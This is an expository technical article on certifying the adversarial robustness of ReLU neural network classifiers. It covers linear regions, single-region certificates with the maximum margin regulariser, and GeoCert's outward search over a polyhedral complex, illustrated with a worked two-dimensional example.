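# Geometric verification of neural network classifiers: GeoCert and related methods

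## Linear regions, decision regions and the distance to a label change

Geometric verification proves how far an input to a neural network can move before the network gives it a different label. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, t), keeping positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Distances are easy to compute for affine functions on flat-sided pieces, so an algorithm can start with the piece that contains the input, look for a label change there, and work outward through the neighbouring pieces until it finds an answer. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) proposed one such algorithm, GeoCert, in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, and several related methods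 search the same pieces in a different order or with less computation.

Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make an accurate network mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but testing has a poor record of showing which ones work. Carlini, Katz and colleagues noted in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) that new attacks had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, although those defences had withstood the attacks their inventors tried. This record has led to interest in proofs, which also cover attacks nobody has tried yet.

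### Scores, labels and the robust radius

A classifier takes an input with d coordinates, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, d is 784 and each coordinate is a brightness between 0 and 1. The margin over another label is the predicted label's score minus that label's score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score.

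An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the network labels differently. The usual measure of closeness is an ℓp distance. If δ is the change to the input, its ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on an image allows every pixel to shift at once by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

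Write F(x) for the label of x, and let q be the input under study. The robust radius of q is

ρ(q) = inf { ‖x − q‖ₚ : F(x) ≠ F(q) },

the distance from q to the nearest input with another label. Other names for it are common: Jordan and colleagues call it pointwise robustness, and *CNN-Cert* (2018) calls it the minimum distortion.

With three or more labels, two scores can be equal at a point where a third is higher, and such a point is not on the decision boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) proves that these false ties never change the radius, provided the scores are continuous and one label scores strictly highest at q. Let c be that label, and take the nearest point to q at which c ties with any other label. If some third label scored higher there, then c, which scored higher than that label at q, would have tied with it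 somewhere on the straight line between the two points. That tie would be nearer to q, which is a contradiction. An algorithm can therefore compute the distance to a tie between c and each other label separately, and keep the smallest.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and verifiers

An adversarial example at distance r from q proves that the robust radius ρ(q) is at most r. Attacks search for such examples, commonly by following the slope of the margin. A failed attack gives no bound on ρ(q), because an adversarial example may still lie close to q in a direction the search did not take.

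A certificate supplies the other side. It is a proof that every input within some distance ε of q has the same label as q, and so that ρ(q) is at least ε. In terms of margins, the proof has to establish that

f_c(x) − f_s(x) > 0 for every rival s and every x with ‖x − q‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where f_c is the score of q's own label. An attack needs one point. A certificate has to deal with infinitely many, which is why it needs some structure in the network to work with.

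The two bounds can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared them on ten images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the upper bounds from an attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. These ratios don't show whether the attack was weak or the certificate was loose. Carlini and colleagues used bisection to narrow the gap to less than 0.001 on a very small network. They started with zero as the lower end and the distance of an attack's best example as the upper end. They then repeatedly used an exact verifier to check whether any adversarial example existed within an intermediate distance, and moved one end according to the result.

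A verifier is an algorithm that takes q and ε and reports whether every input within ε of q keeps the label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, allow it to return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". They call it complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Completeness alone is a weak condition. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because a robust input has none to find. It is not sound, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist, so its "true" is weak evidence of robustness.

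For a sound verifier, the definition reduces to the usual one, in which a complete verifier always answers "robust" or "not robust" given enough time, while an incomplete one leaves some cases undecided (*E-Globe*, 2026). Jordan and colleagues apply the same terms to the radius, calling a verifier complete if it computes ρ(q) exactly and incomplete if it gives a lower bound.

Incomplete verifiers are usually fast because they use a relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no label change, neither does the real one, so the verdict "robust" is sound. If the larger set does contain a label change, it may come from an output that no real input produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the standard remedy, branch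 and bound, in which the verifier splits an inconclusive problem into subproblems, on which the relaxation is tighter, and tries again on each. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses mixed-integer programming (MIP), which gives a general-purpose solver an exact description of the network, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could be either on or off within the distance ε. Region search is a third way to get exact answers, and it uses the geometry described next.

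### Why a fixed activation pattern makes the network affine

Take a network with L hidden layers. Layer k multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and applies ReLU to each coordinate of the result. The output layer multiplies and adds but has no ReLU. If zₖ stands for the values in layer k before ReLU, then

z₁ = W₁x + b₁ and zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ ReLU(zₖ) + bₖ₊₁,

and the last of these vectors holds the scores.

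A neuron is on when its value before ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Now consider only inputs that share one pattern. For all of them, ReLU copies the value of each on neuron and replaces the value of each off neuron with zero. Multiplication by a fixed matrix has exactly this effect. Let Σₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each on neuron of layer k and a 0 for each off neuron. Then ReLU(zₖ) = Σₖzₖ, and the second layer becomes

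z₂ = W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂Σ₁W₁)x + (W₂Σ₁b₁ + b₂).

This is a matrix times x plus a constant vector. The same substitution works at every later layer. Starting from V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁, the rule is

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ΣₖVₖ and aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Σₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁.

At the output layer the scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where V is the product of all the weight matrices with the off neurons zeroed and a collects the biases in the same way. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) give this derivation in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* and point out that V and a can be obtained in one forward pass, with little more computation than the scores alone require. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling layers can be handled the same way with some extra bookkeeping.

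Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through an example network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer's neurons compute x₁, x₂ and −x₂ before ReLU. When the first two are on and the third is off, the layer outputs (x₁, x₂, 0). The second layer's weights turn this into (x₂ − x₁, x₂, 0). If the first two neurons are on in this layer too, the output weights 1, −1 and 1 give (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁. The network therefore outputs −x₁ for every input with this pattern.

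### One inequality per neuron

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope. Before ReLU, each hidden neuron computes v·x + α, where v is its row of Vₖ and α is its entry of aₖ. If the neuron is on, v·x + α > 0, and if it is off, v·x + α ≤ 0, so x lies on one side of the hyperplane v·x + α = 0. A network with N hidden neurons gives N such conditions, which together define the polytope. In the case above, the conditions reduce to x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁, which define a wedge.

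The inequality for a neuron in a deep layer uses a formula that is correct only if the earlier neurons are in their assumed states. The same list includes the conditions for those states. Stargalla and colleagues prove layer by layer that the points satisfying the whole list are exactly the inputs with that pattern.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Verification papers often call these regions polytopes, although geometers reserve that word for bounded sets and a linear region may be unbounded. For images, the difference disappears once brightness is restricted to between 0 and 1, because every region is then bounded. It is convenient to count the boundary between two regions as part of both. The network is continuous, so the two affine formulas agree there.

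*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes the surface on which each neuron switches. This surface is a single hyperplane for a neuron in the first layer, but for a later neuron it bends wherever it crosses the switching surface of an earlier one. In the six-neuron network, the first neuron of the second layer switches along the line x₂ = x₁ where x₁ is positive and along x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative, with the bend at the origin. Except for unusual choices of weights, two regions that share a facet (a flat side one dimension lower than the regions) differ in the state of exactly one neuron.

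Most of the N inequalities are usually redundant because the others already imply them. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of facets per region is at most 2d, whatever the width and depth of the network. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons that reads 784-pixel images has 10,000 inequalities for each region, but on average no more than 1,568 of them form facets. This average is over all regions, though, and in their experiments the regions that contained data points, which are where a verifier starts, tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

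Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature, so counts from different papers may not be comparable. Their six-neuron network has seven activation patterns. Two of these occur only along a line, which leaves five regions with an interior. Three of the five compute the same function, −x₂, so there are only three regions if they are defined by function alone. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats such coincidences as exceptional and assumes that neighbouring patterns have different slopes. This assumption is reasonable, but it fails wherever an entire later layer is off, because a neuron that flips earlier in the network then has no effect on the output. Region search does not depend on the assumption, because the algorithms distinguish regions by activation pattern and only regions with an interior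 matter.

### Decision regions

A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive one label. Linear regions depend on what the neurons do inside the network, and decision regions only on which score comes out on top. The two meet in a simple way. Inside one linear region the margin of label c over label s is

f_c(x) − f_s(x) = (V_c − V_s)·x + (a_c − a_s),

where V_c is the row of V for label c. The margin is zero on a hyperplane, so the decision boundary is flat inside each linear region. With K labels, as Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, set out, K − 1 such inequalities cut out the share of a linear region that belongs to label c, and that share is again a polytope. A decision region is the union of these shares over all linear regions. Some linear regions lie wholly within one decision region, and others are split among several.

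The union of polytopes need not be convex, and a large decision region can still have its boundary close to the inputs that matter. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied six classifiers of photographs. For each classifier, they built 1,000 closed loops, each made of images with a single label, and tried to fill each loop with a surface of images that kept that label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, although they checked labels only at sampled points. Decision regions of this sort stay connected over long distances. Earlier work had found that pairs of images with the same label could be joined by paths that kept the label, even in classifiers that small changes to an image could fool. The robust radius depends only on the nearest part of the boundary, so the overall size of a decision region is a poor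 guide to it.

Flatness makes an exact search possible in principle. Croce and Hein observe that finding the nearest label change within one linear region is a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle: a quadratic program for ℓ2 distance and a linear program for ℓ∞. The number of linear regions is finite, so solving the problem in every region and keeping the smallest distance gives the robust radius. This is a short calculation for a network with three neurons, but a network of practical size has far too many regions to search them all.

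### A running example with a known answer

Consider a classifier with input (x₁, x₂) and two labels, A and B. With two labels only the margin matters, and here the margin of A over B is

g(x₁, x₂) = 14 − ReLU(x₂ + 10) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x₁ − 1).

The label is A when g > 0 and B otherwise. At the query point q = (0, 0), the first neuron has the value 10 and the other two are off, so g = 14 − 10 = 4 and the label is A.

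Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable on/off patterns, but *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many such combinations are infeasible. Here the second neuron is on only when x₁ > 1 and the third only when x₁ < −1, so they are never on together, which leaves six linear regions. Three lie below the line x₂ = −10, where the first neuron is off. The other three lie above it and include the area near the origin: x₁ < −1, −1 < x₁ < 1, and x₁ > 1.

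The matrix formula gives g on each region. For x₁ > 1, the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The first two have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) in W₁, biases 10 and −1, and output weights −1 and −3. Therefore V = −1·(0, 1) − 3·(1, 0) = (−3, −1) and a = 14 − 1·10 − 3·(−1) = 7, so g = 7 − 3x₁ − x₂ in this region. The same steps give g = 4 − x₂ in the middle region and g = 1 − 3x₁ − x₂ in the left region.

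The decision region of A includes part of each of these three regions and is not convex. The points (−2, 6.5) and (1, 3.5) both have g = 0.5 and label A, but their midpoint, (−0.5, 5), has g = −1 and label B.

Rough bounds on the robust radius take little computation. At the origin, g decreases fastest in the upward direction. An attack that moves in this direction reaches g = 0 at (0, 4), so the radius is at most 4. The slope of g is nowhere steeper than √10, the length of (−3, −1), and g must fall from 4 to 0, so the radius is at least 4/√10 ≈ 1.265.

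Checking the linear regions one at a time gives the exact distance to a label change. The ℓ2 distance from a point q to a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is |w·q + b| / ‖w‖₂, and the nearest point on the hyperplane is the projection of q, q − ((w·q + b)/‖w‖₂²)·w. The projection counts only if it lies in the region where the formula for g is valid.

| Linear region (with x₂ > −10) | g in the region | Nearest label change in the region | ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) |
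|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < −1 | 1 − 3x₁ − x₂ | (−1, 4), on its wall | √17 ≈ 4.123 |
| −1 < x₁ < 1 | 4 − x₂ | (0, 4) | 4 |
| x₁ > 1 | 7 − 3x₁ − x₂ | (2.1, 0.7) | 7/√10 ≈ 2.214 |

In the middle region the boundary is the line x₂ = 4, and the projection of the origin onto it is (0, 4), which lies inside the region. In the right region the boundary is 3x₁ + x₂ = 7, at distance 7/√10 from the origin, and the projection is (7/10)·(3, 1) = (2.1, 0.7). This point is also inside its region, because its first coordinate exceeds 1. The original formula gives g(2.1, 0.7) = 14 − 10.7 − 3.3 = 0, which confirms that the point is on the boundary.

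In the left region, x₁ ≤ −1, the decision boundary lies on the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 1. The point on this line closest to the origin is (0.3, 0.1), at distance 1/√10 ≈ 0.316, but it is in the middle region, where g follows a different formula and equals 3.9, so the label does not change there. Within the left region, points on the line get farther from the origin as x₁ decreases, so the nearest one is (−1, 4), on the wall, at distance √17. Every point of the three lower regions is at least 10 from the origin, so the nearest label change cannot be in any of them.

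The robust radius of (0, 0) is therefore 7/√10 ≈ 2.214 in ℓ2 distance. The nearest label change is at (2.1, 0.7), across the wall x₁ = 1 from the query point's region.

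## Certifying an input from its own linear region

The running example needed a distance calculation in every linear region. A certificate that takes less computation uses only the region that contains the input. Croce and colleagues derived it in 2018, along with a training method that makes this certificate and other verifiers succeed more often. The certificate compares the input's distance to the edge of its region with its distance to the nearest point where the label would change if the region's affine formula applied everywhere.

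### Distance to a hyperplane in any ℓp norm

The previous section gave the ℓ2 distance from a point to a hyperplane. Other norms change only the denominator. Suppose that a change δ carries x onto the hyperplane w·z + b = 0, so that w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits the dot product that a change of a given size can produce:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. Substituting for w·δ and dividing by ‖w‖_q shows that δ has size at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always attains equality in Hölder's inequality, so this is the exact distance:

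distₚ(x, hyperplane) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches a hyperplane moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the point closer to the hyperplane. In the running example, the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 7 is 2.214 from the origin in ℓ2 distance but only 7/(3 + 1) = 1.75 in ℓ∞ distance, and the nearest point in ℓ∞ is (1.75, 1.75).

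### The two distances

Each hidden neuron j contributes one possible wall of the region, the hyperplane where vⱼ·x + αⱼ is zero. The distance to the region's edge is

d_B(x) = min over hidden neurons j of |vⱼ·x + αⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖_q.

We do not need to identify the redundant hyperplanes first, because the projection of x onto the nearest hyperplane lies on the region's boundary. No other hyperplane is closer to x, so the projection satisfies all the other inequalities.

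The second distance treats the region's affine formula as if it held everywhere. If c is the label of x and V is the region's matrix, as before, then

d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖V_c − V_s‖_q.

On the input's linear region, the network agrees with an affine classifier. The exact robust radius of that classifier at the input is the distance to its nearest decision hyperplane, extended beyond the region if necessary.

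The theorem of Croce and colleagues has two cases.

**If d_B ≤ d_D, the robust radius is at least d_B.** Every point closer to x than d_B lies in x's linear region, so the affine formula is correct there. Every decision hyperplane is at least d_B from x, so all the margins remain positive at these points and the label is the same as at x.

**If d_D ≤ d_B, the robust radius is exactly d_D.** By the same argument, no point closer than d_D has another label. It remains to show that a label change occurs at d_D. The projection of x onto the nearest decision hyperplane is d_D away, which is no farther than the region's edge. It therefore lies in the region or on its edge, where the affine formula is correct, and the tie that the formula predicts is real. (If the two distances are equal, this counts a tie on the edge as a label change.)

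The smaller of the two distances is thus always a certificate. When d_D is larger than d_B, d_D alone is not a certificate, because the network may follow a different formula before the input has moved that far.

At the origin in the running example, the three neurons have values 10, −1 and −1 before ReLU and weight rows of length 1. Their hyperplanes are therefore at distances 10, 1 and 1, so d_B = 1. The margin in this region is 4 − x₂, so d_D = 4. The certificate is 1, which is less than half of the true radius of 2.214 and also weaker than the bound of 1.265 from the steepest slope of the margin. At the query point (0, 3.5), the walls at x₁ = ±1 are still 1 away, but the margin is 0.5, so d_D = 0.5 and the certificate equals the true radius.

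For images, the certificate can account for the requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The nearest point on a hyperplane may violate these limits, in which case the nearest valid image on it is farther away. Finding that image is a convex problem with no closed formula, but its dual has only one variable. Croce and colleagues sort the hyperplanes by their distances without the limits, which never exceed the distances with them, and solve the restricted problem in that order. They stop once the smallest restricted distance found is below the next unrestricted one. Accounting for the limits raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

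### Training for larger regions

Ordinary training produces linear regions far too small for useful certificates. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, independently derived the same edge distance and measured it on a fully connected network for MNIST digits. The median test image was 0.0006 from its region's edge in ℓ2 distance, and no two of the 10,000 test images shared a region. Croce and colleagues test ℓ2 robustness on MNIST at a distance of 0.3, 500 times as far.

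Their remedy is the maximum margin regulariser (MMR), a penalty that training adds to the usual loss. For a training input x with true label y, it is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d̄_D(x)/γ_D).

Here d̄_D is d_D computed with the true label y in place of the predicted label c. It is negative when the network mislabels the input, so mistakes always incur a penalty. The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and each term drops to zero once its distance reaches the target. The weight λ scales the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. With both targets at 2, the origin in the running example has a penalty of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, all of it from the nearby walls.

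In practice, the first term averages over the k_B nearest neuron hyperplanes and the second over the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes, so each training step moves many hyperplanes at once. In the experiments, k_B started at 10% of the hidden neurons and fell to 2% by the end of training. The best targets were usually 1.5 to 2 times the distance at which the network was meant to be robust.

The region term needs the gradient of every hidden neuron with respect to the input, which takes a lot of computation with back-propagation. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients with forward passes instead. They fix the activation pattern, which makes the network affine, and feed it the zero vector and one unit vector for each input coordinate. Subtracting the neurons' values at zero from their values at a unit vector gives their slopes along that coordinate. This made a training step about 12 times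 faster than with back-propagation.

### Why larger regions speed up other verifiers

A neuron is unstable if it could switch within the distance ε under test. In a mixed-integer program (MIP), only unstable neurons need a yes-or-no variable. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the worst-case search grows like 2 to the power of the number of unstable neurons, so stabilising ten neurons can cut the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

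If all the walls of a region are farther than ε from the input, no neuron is unstable and the network is affine everywhere within ε of the input. If a few walls are closer, an MIP solver has only a few neurons to branch on. This is approximate for neurons in deep layers, because their switching surfaces bend. The single-region certificate depends only on the nearest wall, but moving any wall beyond ε makes the MIP problem easier to solve, which is another reason to average over many hyperplanes.

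Croce and colleagues measured the effect on convolutional networks for MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and a timeout of 120 seconds per image. For the network trained without the regulariser, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified at most 1% of them. Since 1,000 timeouts would take 2,000 minutes, the solver timed out on nearly every image, and how long it would need to finish is unknown. For networks trained with the regulariser, it took 35 to 79 minutes and reached an answer for between 99.3% and 100% of the images. Both figures improved as λ rose to 2, but at λ = 3 the network became less robust and verification slowed down.

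### How often the certificate is exact

The second case of the theorem gives the exact ℓ2 radius without a search. The table shows how often that case applied to test images, with and without the regulariser. The datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic-sign photographs. Both fully connected designs have 1,024 hidden neurons, one in a single layer and the other spread over ten layers.

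| Dataset | Network | Solved exactly, with MMR | Solved exactly, without | Test error, with MMR | Test error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 hidden layer | 99.97% | 1.12% | 11.15% | 12.27% |
| Traffic signs | 10 hidden layers | 94.86% | 0.14% | 12.82% | 11.28% |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.40% | 6.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 hidden layer | 11.22% | 0.37% | 10.22% | 9.61% |
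| Fashion-MNIST | 10 hidden layers | 9.90% | 0.04% | 11.73% | 10.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.09% | 0.00% | 10.30% | 8.86% |
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer | 0.20% | 0.02% | 1.51% | 1.59% |
| MNIST | 10 hidden layers | 0.06% | 0.02% | 1.87% | 1.81% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.17% | 0.97% |

(Elsewhere the paper counts 12,596 of 12,630 images for the first row, which is 99.73%.)

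A high share of exact answers means that the decision boundary is usually closer than the region's edge, not that the network is highly robust. On traffic signs, the one-layer network had an average single-region bound of 0.69, equal to the average upper bound. On MNIST, the average single-region bound was 0.22, while the nearest adversarial examples found by an attack were on average 1.69 away. The MNIST network was probably more robust, but its certificates could not extend past the region's edge. A relaxation by Wong and Kolter, which is not confined to one region, certified 0.69 on the same MNIST network. Checking up to five neighbouring regions raised the geometric bound only to 0.29, so a geometric method would have to search far more of the input space, as GeoCert does.

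The exact radii can also be used to test attacks such as Carlini–Wagner, since they show how much larger an attack's smallest adversarial perturbation is than the true minimum.

### What the region term contributes

To test whether the region term matters, Croce and colleagues trained networks with only the decision-boundary term and compared them with networks trained with both terms, using Wong and Kolter's relaxation to compute certified distances. The average distance was smaller without the region term in all six comparisons. It fell from 0.69 to 0.35 on MNIST with one hidden layer, and from 0.68 to 0.13 on Fashion-MNIST with ten layers.

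The distances that attacks needed showed no such pattern. With one hidden layer, the average on MNIST was 1.69 both with and without the region term, while on Fashion-MNIST it was larger without the term, at 1.30 against 0.85. So the region term seems mainly to make existing robustness provable. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the networks without the term had lower test error in five of the six cases. Linear regions may still have a theoretical link to robustness itself, since *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* proves a bound relating the density of region boundaries to the total variation of the network's function.

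### The cost in accuracy

In the table above, the regulariser raises test error by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and lowers it in two cases. Those networks were chosen to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Training for certified robustness at a fixed distance raises test error more. For convolutional networks and ℓ∞ changes, it rose from 0.91% to 1.65% on MNIST (limit 0.1), from 7.11% to 13.31% on traffic signs (limit 4/255), and from 24.63% to 34.61% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (limit 2/255).

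Adding adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, improved the certificates on most datasets. On MNIST, the combination had a test error of 1.19%, and verifiers could not certify 3.6% of the images. On CIFAR-10, these figures were 35.38% and 54.2%.

A rival method penalises unstable neurons directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gain from making most weights zero. On the same MNIST architecture, their published result left 5.7% of images uncertified, compared with 3.6% for MMR plus adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the two methods left 54.1% and 54.2% uncertified, but MMR plus adversarial training had a test error 3.5 percentage points lower.

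### What later work has made of it

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, extended the regulariser to every ℓp norm at once by enlarging regions in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance together. If the half-space on the input's side of a wall or decision hyperplane contains both an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ around the input, it also contains every line segment between the two balls. The combined shape contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about √(ε₁ε∞). For MNIST images with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, this gives an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.316, whereas the two balls alone would give only about 0.105.

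This training left 20.8% of MNIST images uncertified against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, while every other method tested left at least 99.9% uncertified. Accuracy was again lower, with a test error on CIFAR-10 of 46.96%, twice that of ordinary training.

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, kept the distance formula but did not restrict the certificate to the input's linear region. They judged single-region bounds trivial in practice, because regions stay very small even in robust networks. This judgment fits the MNIST results above better than those for fully connected traffic-sign networks. Their method first computes an affine lower bound on each margin that holds everywhere within ε of the input, regardless of which neurons switch. It then measures the distance d from the input to the hyperplane where that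 bound reaches zero. The certified radius is the smaller of ε and d.

The running example shows the gain. Take ε = 2 at the origin. The first neuron stays on throughout. The second can switch, and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is at most (x₁ + 2)/4 for x₁ between −2 and 2. The third neuron adds to the margin, so replacing it with zero is safe. Therefore

g ≥ 14 − (x₂ + 10) − 3(x₁ + 2)/4 = 2.5 − 0.75x₁ − x₂.

The certificate is the distance from the origin to the zero line of this bound, 2.5/√(0.75² + 1²) = 2, which is twice the single-region value.

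Liu and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge this distance. With the same convolutional design and an exact MIP verifier, 47.87% of CIFAR-10 images were not provably robust, compared with 54.2% for MMR with adversarial training. Test error was 26.66%, compared with about 35%.

Certified training has since moved to interval bounds, which track a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) does not include MMR, and its certified methods are all based on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with learning from a second, adversarially trained network. Its method certifies 98.53% of MNIST images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 79.21% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images.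 At the same limits, MMR with adversarial training certified 96.4% of MNIST images and 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images, with 64.6% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Part of this gain comes from a larger network and a newer verifier. But a better verifier is not enough on its own, since the newer one could not certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained networks within 1,000 seconds each.

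Later work has also found benefits in keeping neurons stable near the data. Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST, interval-bound training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a leading form of adversarial training. They restricted their benchmark to ℓ∞ because they knew of no certified training method for other norms that scaled to large networks, so later methods have not kept MMR's ability to handle any ℓp distance. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, applies penalties on unstable neurons and loose bounds outside classification, to networks that stand in for complicated functions in optimisation problems. The penalties reduced MIP solving times by up to four orders of magnitude.

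## GeoCert: searching outward region by region

The single-region certificate ends at the nearest wall of the input's linear region, because the network follows a different affine formula on the other side. GeoCert, developed by Jordan and colleagues, computes that formula and continues searching, crossing as many walls as needed to reach the nearest label change. It provides a valid lower bound on the robust radius at every stage, and the bound equals the radius when the search ends.

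### Fitting a ball into a decision region

A ball of radius t around q is the set of inputs within distance t of q. It is round in ℓ2 distance and a cube in ℓ∞ distance. The robust radius is the radius of the largest ball around q that fits inside q's decision region. Jordan and colleagues call this ball the centred Chebyshev ball. The name comes from the related problem of finding the Chebyshev centre of a polytope, where the centre of the ball may also move.

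The largest ball around q that fits inside a single linear region touches the nearest wall, so its radius is the edge distance d_B from the previous section.

A decision region is a union of many polytopes, one for each linear region it overlaps. The ball can cross the walls between neighbouring polytopes, so only the outer boundary of the union limits its size. The distances to the hyperplanes are no longer enough to determine that size, because the outer boundary usually contains only a small part of each hyperplane, as in the left region of the running example.

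One way to find the ball is to divide the outer boundary into convex pieces, compute the distance from q to each piece and keep the smallest. Finding each distance is a convex optimisation problem, so whether the method is practical depends on the number of pieces.

### How many pieces the boundary has

The outer boundary of an arbitrary union of polytopes can have an enormous number of flat patches. Jordan and colleagues prove this with a construction that, in three dimensions, passes 100 very thin slabs through a thick slab at right angles to its two flat sides. Each thin slab covers a strip of both sides, leaving only the patches between the strips on the outer boundary. If no two strips are parallel and no three overlap at one point, each side has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 patches, although only 202 inequalities describe all 101 slabs. In n dimensions, k slabs can produce on the order of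 k^(n−1) patches.

This happens because the slabs cut through one another, which polytopes in a polyhedral complex cannot do. A polyhedral complex is a collection of polytopes in which any two that meet intersect in a whole face of both, where a face can be a facet, an edge or a corner. Square tiles in a regular grid form a polyhedral complex, but bricks in an ordinary wall do not, because each brick rests on halves of two others, and half of a brick's top is not a face of that brick.

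In a polyhedral complex, every facet belongs to one or two polytopes, and the outer boundary of the union consists of the facets that belong to only one. There are at most as many of these boundary facets as there are inequalities describing the polytopes. Jordan and colleagues show that an algorithm can list them in time polynomial in the dimension, the number of polytopes and the number of inequalities.

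Verification is still hard, because the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing the ℓ∞ robust radius exactly is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Approximating the radius is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 lower bound within a factor of roughly ln N of the true radius for every network with N neurons.

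### Why linear regions meet along whole faces

Jordan and colleagues prove that linear regions form a polyhedral complex by adding the neurons one at a time, beginning with the first layer. A first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive across a single hyperplane. Where this hyperplane passes through a polytope, it cuts it in two, and the cut is a facet of both pieces.

The harder case is when a new neuron cuts two neighbouring polytopes that share a face. If the two cuts met that face in different places, the corner of one resulting polytope would touch the middle of another's side, as in the brick wall. The central lemma of the proof states that if the cuts agree on the shared face, the resulting polytopes again form a polyhedral complex. The lemma's proof treats four cases, in which the cut misses the shared face, touches it only along its edge, contains all of it, or passes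 through its middle.

First-layer neurons satisfy the condition because the same hyperplane cuts P and Q. A neuron in a later layer has a different affine formula in each polytope, so it cuts them along different hyperplanes. But its value before ReLU is a continuous function of the input, so the two formulas agree on the shared face. They are therefore zero at the same points of that face, and the cuts meet there. The bend at the origin in the six-neuron network from the first section is one such meeting point.

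The same lemma applies when the regions are divided by predicted label. The margin over each rival class is continuous and is affine on every linear region, so cutting the regions along the set where a margin is zero still gives a polyhedral complex. Restricting the inputs to valid images also gives a polyhedral complex.

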